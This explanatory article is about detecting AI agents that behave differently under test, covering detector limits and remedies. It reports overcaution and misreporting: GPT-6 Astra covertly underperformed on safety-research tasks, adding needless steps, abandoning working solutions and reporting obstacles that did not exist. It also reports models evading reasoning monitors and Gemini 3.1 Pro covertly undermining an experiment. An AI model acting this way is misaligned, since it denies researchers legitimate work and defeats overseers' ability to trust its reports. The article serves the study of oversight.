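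Language models often notice such signs. In an OpenAI study that Exame describes, six models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes of real coding work. Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI told it that the reasoning was being monitored, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. OpenAI concludes in its safety overview that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. It bases this largely on tests in which it instructed the models to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading the monitors in some tests, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

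This makes a fall in alarms hard to interpret, because the number of alarms depends on both how often the agent misbehaves and how much of that misbehaviour the detector catches. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI counted about half as many serious flags for GPT-6 Astra as for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or the monitors may have caught a smaller share of its misbehaviour.

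In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research taught two models to reason about a written rule against covert actions. Covert actions in tests fell about 30-fold, but the models often realised that they were being tested, as Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports. If the models had only learned to behave well when they recognised a test, they would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests to produce a 30-fold fall. In the later study, the highest rate at which models wrote that they suspected a test was 83.7%, which would produce only about a sixfold fall. Recognition therefore probably doesn't explain the whole reduction. The comparison is loose, though, because the models and tests were different and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

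### An upper limit for every detector

Let $P$ be the distribution of trajectories recorded from a normal agent and $Q$ the distribution recorded from a changed one. A detector raises an alarm for some set $A$ of possible records, so its false-positive rate is $P(A)$ and its true-positive rate is $Q(A)$. The difference between the two rates has an upper limit:

$$Q(A)-P(A)\;\le\;\tfrac12\sum_\tau|Q(\tau)-P(\tau)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)}.$$

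The middle quantity is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any set of records. The second step is Pinsker's inequality. If the KL divergence over the whole record is 0.02 nats, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$, so a detector with a 5% false positive rate catches at most 15% of the changed agent's records. This limit applies to any detector that uses the same records, including a larger network or a more careful human reader.

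Even the best detector may fall well short of this limit. Take the policy that turns a dial up 55% of the time instead of 50%, with four turns in each record, so that the total KL divergence is 0.02 nats. The most suspicious record is one with four upward turns, which the normal policy produces 6.25% of the time and the changed policy 9.15%. Raising an alarm on a random 80% of such records gives 5% false positives and catches 7.3% of the changed policy's records, the most that any detector can catch at that false positive rate.

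If the difference is steady, evidence accumulates as the record grows, so a sequential test will eventually detect it, though smaller differences take longer. Above 2 nats, this form of the limit exceeds 1 and no longer rules anything out.

The limit treats every record from the changed agent as one the detector should flag. An agent that deletes a database in one episode out of 100 and otherwise acts normally is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the normal agent, yet the deletion episode may be very easy to detect. To measure how detectable such episodes are, an engineer should let $Q$ describe only those episodes.

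If an agent acts exactly like the normal one throughout a test, $P$ and $Q$ are identical and every detector's true-positive rate equals its false-positive rate. This is true even if the agent starts misbehaving after the test ends, because the test records don't cover that period. A clean test is evidence about later behaviour only if there is reason to think the agent will act the same way in later situations.

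The same inequality also limits the agent. If a test and real work give it nearly the same observations, no policy can behave very differently in the two.

### Covert underperformance on safety research

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra's work got worse when the task looked like safety research. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese news site IT之家 (IT Home), reports that staff first noticed this in August. The model added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher using it to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days, then advanced quickly after switching to another model.

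OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of these sessions, and the reasoning in most of them contained no obvious decision to underperform, according to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. An unfinished task is hard to recognise as misbehaviour because honest agents also fail at difficult work.

OpenAI exposed the problem by giving models pairs of programming tasks with technically identical code. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. A hidden grading scheme measured how much of each task the model completed. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

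IT Home reports how the gap changed as OpenAI excluded more of the sessions:

| Sessions excluded | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those with a written intention to withhold help covertly | 4.7 |
| Also those with even a brief ethical doubt in the reasoning | 0.75 |

Most of the gap therefore came from sessions in which the model wrote down an ethical doubt but neither refused nor wrote that it would hold back. An alarm for ethical doubts would still be a poor detector, because such doubts are much more common than explicit decisions to give less help without telling the user. In OpenAI's records of everyday use, doubts appeared in 7.9% of the reasoning logs for safety research and 2.9% of those for ordinary capabilities research. The explicit decisions appeared in only 0.25% and 0.11% of tasks, respectively.

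Because the underlying code was the same, the matched tasks are strong evidence that the framing made Astra complete less work, but they are much weaker evidence about why. Excluding sessions with doubts nearly removes the gap, but the doubts may not have caused it. The framing could have produced both the doubts and the poor work, or the model may have been more likely to express doubts in sessions that were already going badly.

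OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities or strategically obstructing safety research, though it couldn't rule out motives missing from the written reasoning. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious, which would fit the finding that the gap grew by 50% when the model was told to be careful.

Training may have selected for the behaviour, since the gap grew from close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning to six points. In some tests, one of the graders used in training rated covert underperformance above both open refusal and full completion, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader was the cause. Subtracting the weight changes produced by one set of training examples removed the gap, but further experiments did not show that those examples alone could explain it. The cause remains unknown, so a team couldn't be confident that changing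 the grader or dropping those examples would prevent the problem in its next model.

### What the remedies cost

Random audits are the most direct remedy for behaviour that differs between tests and real work. People review a random sample of finished episodes, chosen without regard to anomaly scores, so a detector's blind spots can't affect the sample. Because the episodes are chosen afterwards, the agent has no sign while it works that a particular episode will be audited. The main cost is paying the reviewers. If 300 audits find no bad episodes, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most about 1% of episodes are bad. At $50 per review, those audits cost $15,000. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean reviews and $1.5 million. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad episodes they read, both limits double.

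Reviewers can also question the agent. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly undermined an experiment it objected to and disclosed this only when asked directly. Asking takes very little effort, but an agent that has already concealed something may answer falsely, so a denial is weak evidence.

Keeping a measure out of training, as with hidden tests for coding agents, prevents training from selecting for agents that game it, but engineers lose a training signal that is often the best they have. The protection also weakens if they keep retraining until a model passes. If a held-out check catches a hacking model 80% of the time and a team tests five hacking models, there is a 67% chance that at least one passes. As when choosing between checkpoints, the team needs a separate set of tasks for the final decision, and can use it only once.

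Matched comparisons can reveal a difference too small or too ordinary to stand out in any one session. They need careful construction, because a change of wording that also makes a task harder would create a gap by itself. They also need many graded items. Distinguishing 10% from 16% with 80% power at the 1% level would take about 630 independent items under each framing. Items from the same task usually succeed or fail together, which raises the number needed, although comparing paired tasks offsets some of the increase. A comparison only detects a dependence that somebody thought to test. OpenAI compared safety research with capabilities research because its staff had complained. An agent that worked badly only for one customer or in one programming language would have passed that comparison.

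Monitoring after approval covers situations that the tests left out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks and released to a limited group of OpenAI staff. The model failed in ways that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access. Such monitoring uses computing time and reviewers' attention and produces false alarms for as long as the agent runs. It also detects many failures only after they have happened, so irreversible actions still need a check beforehand.
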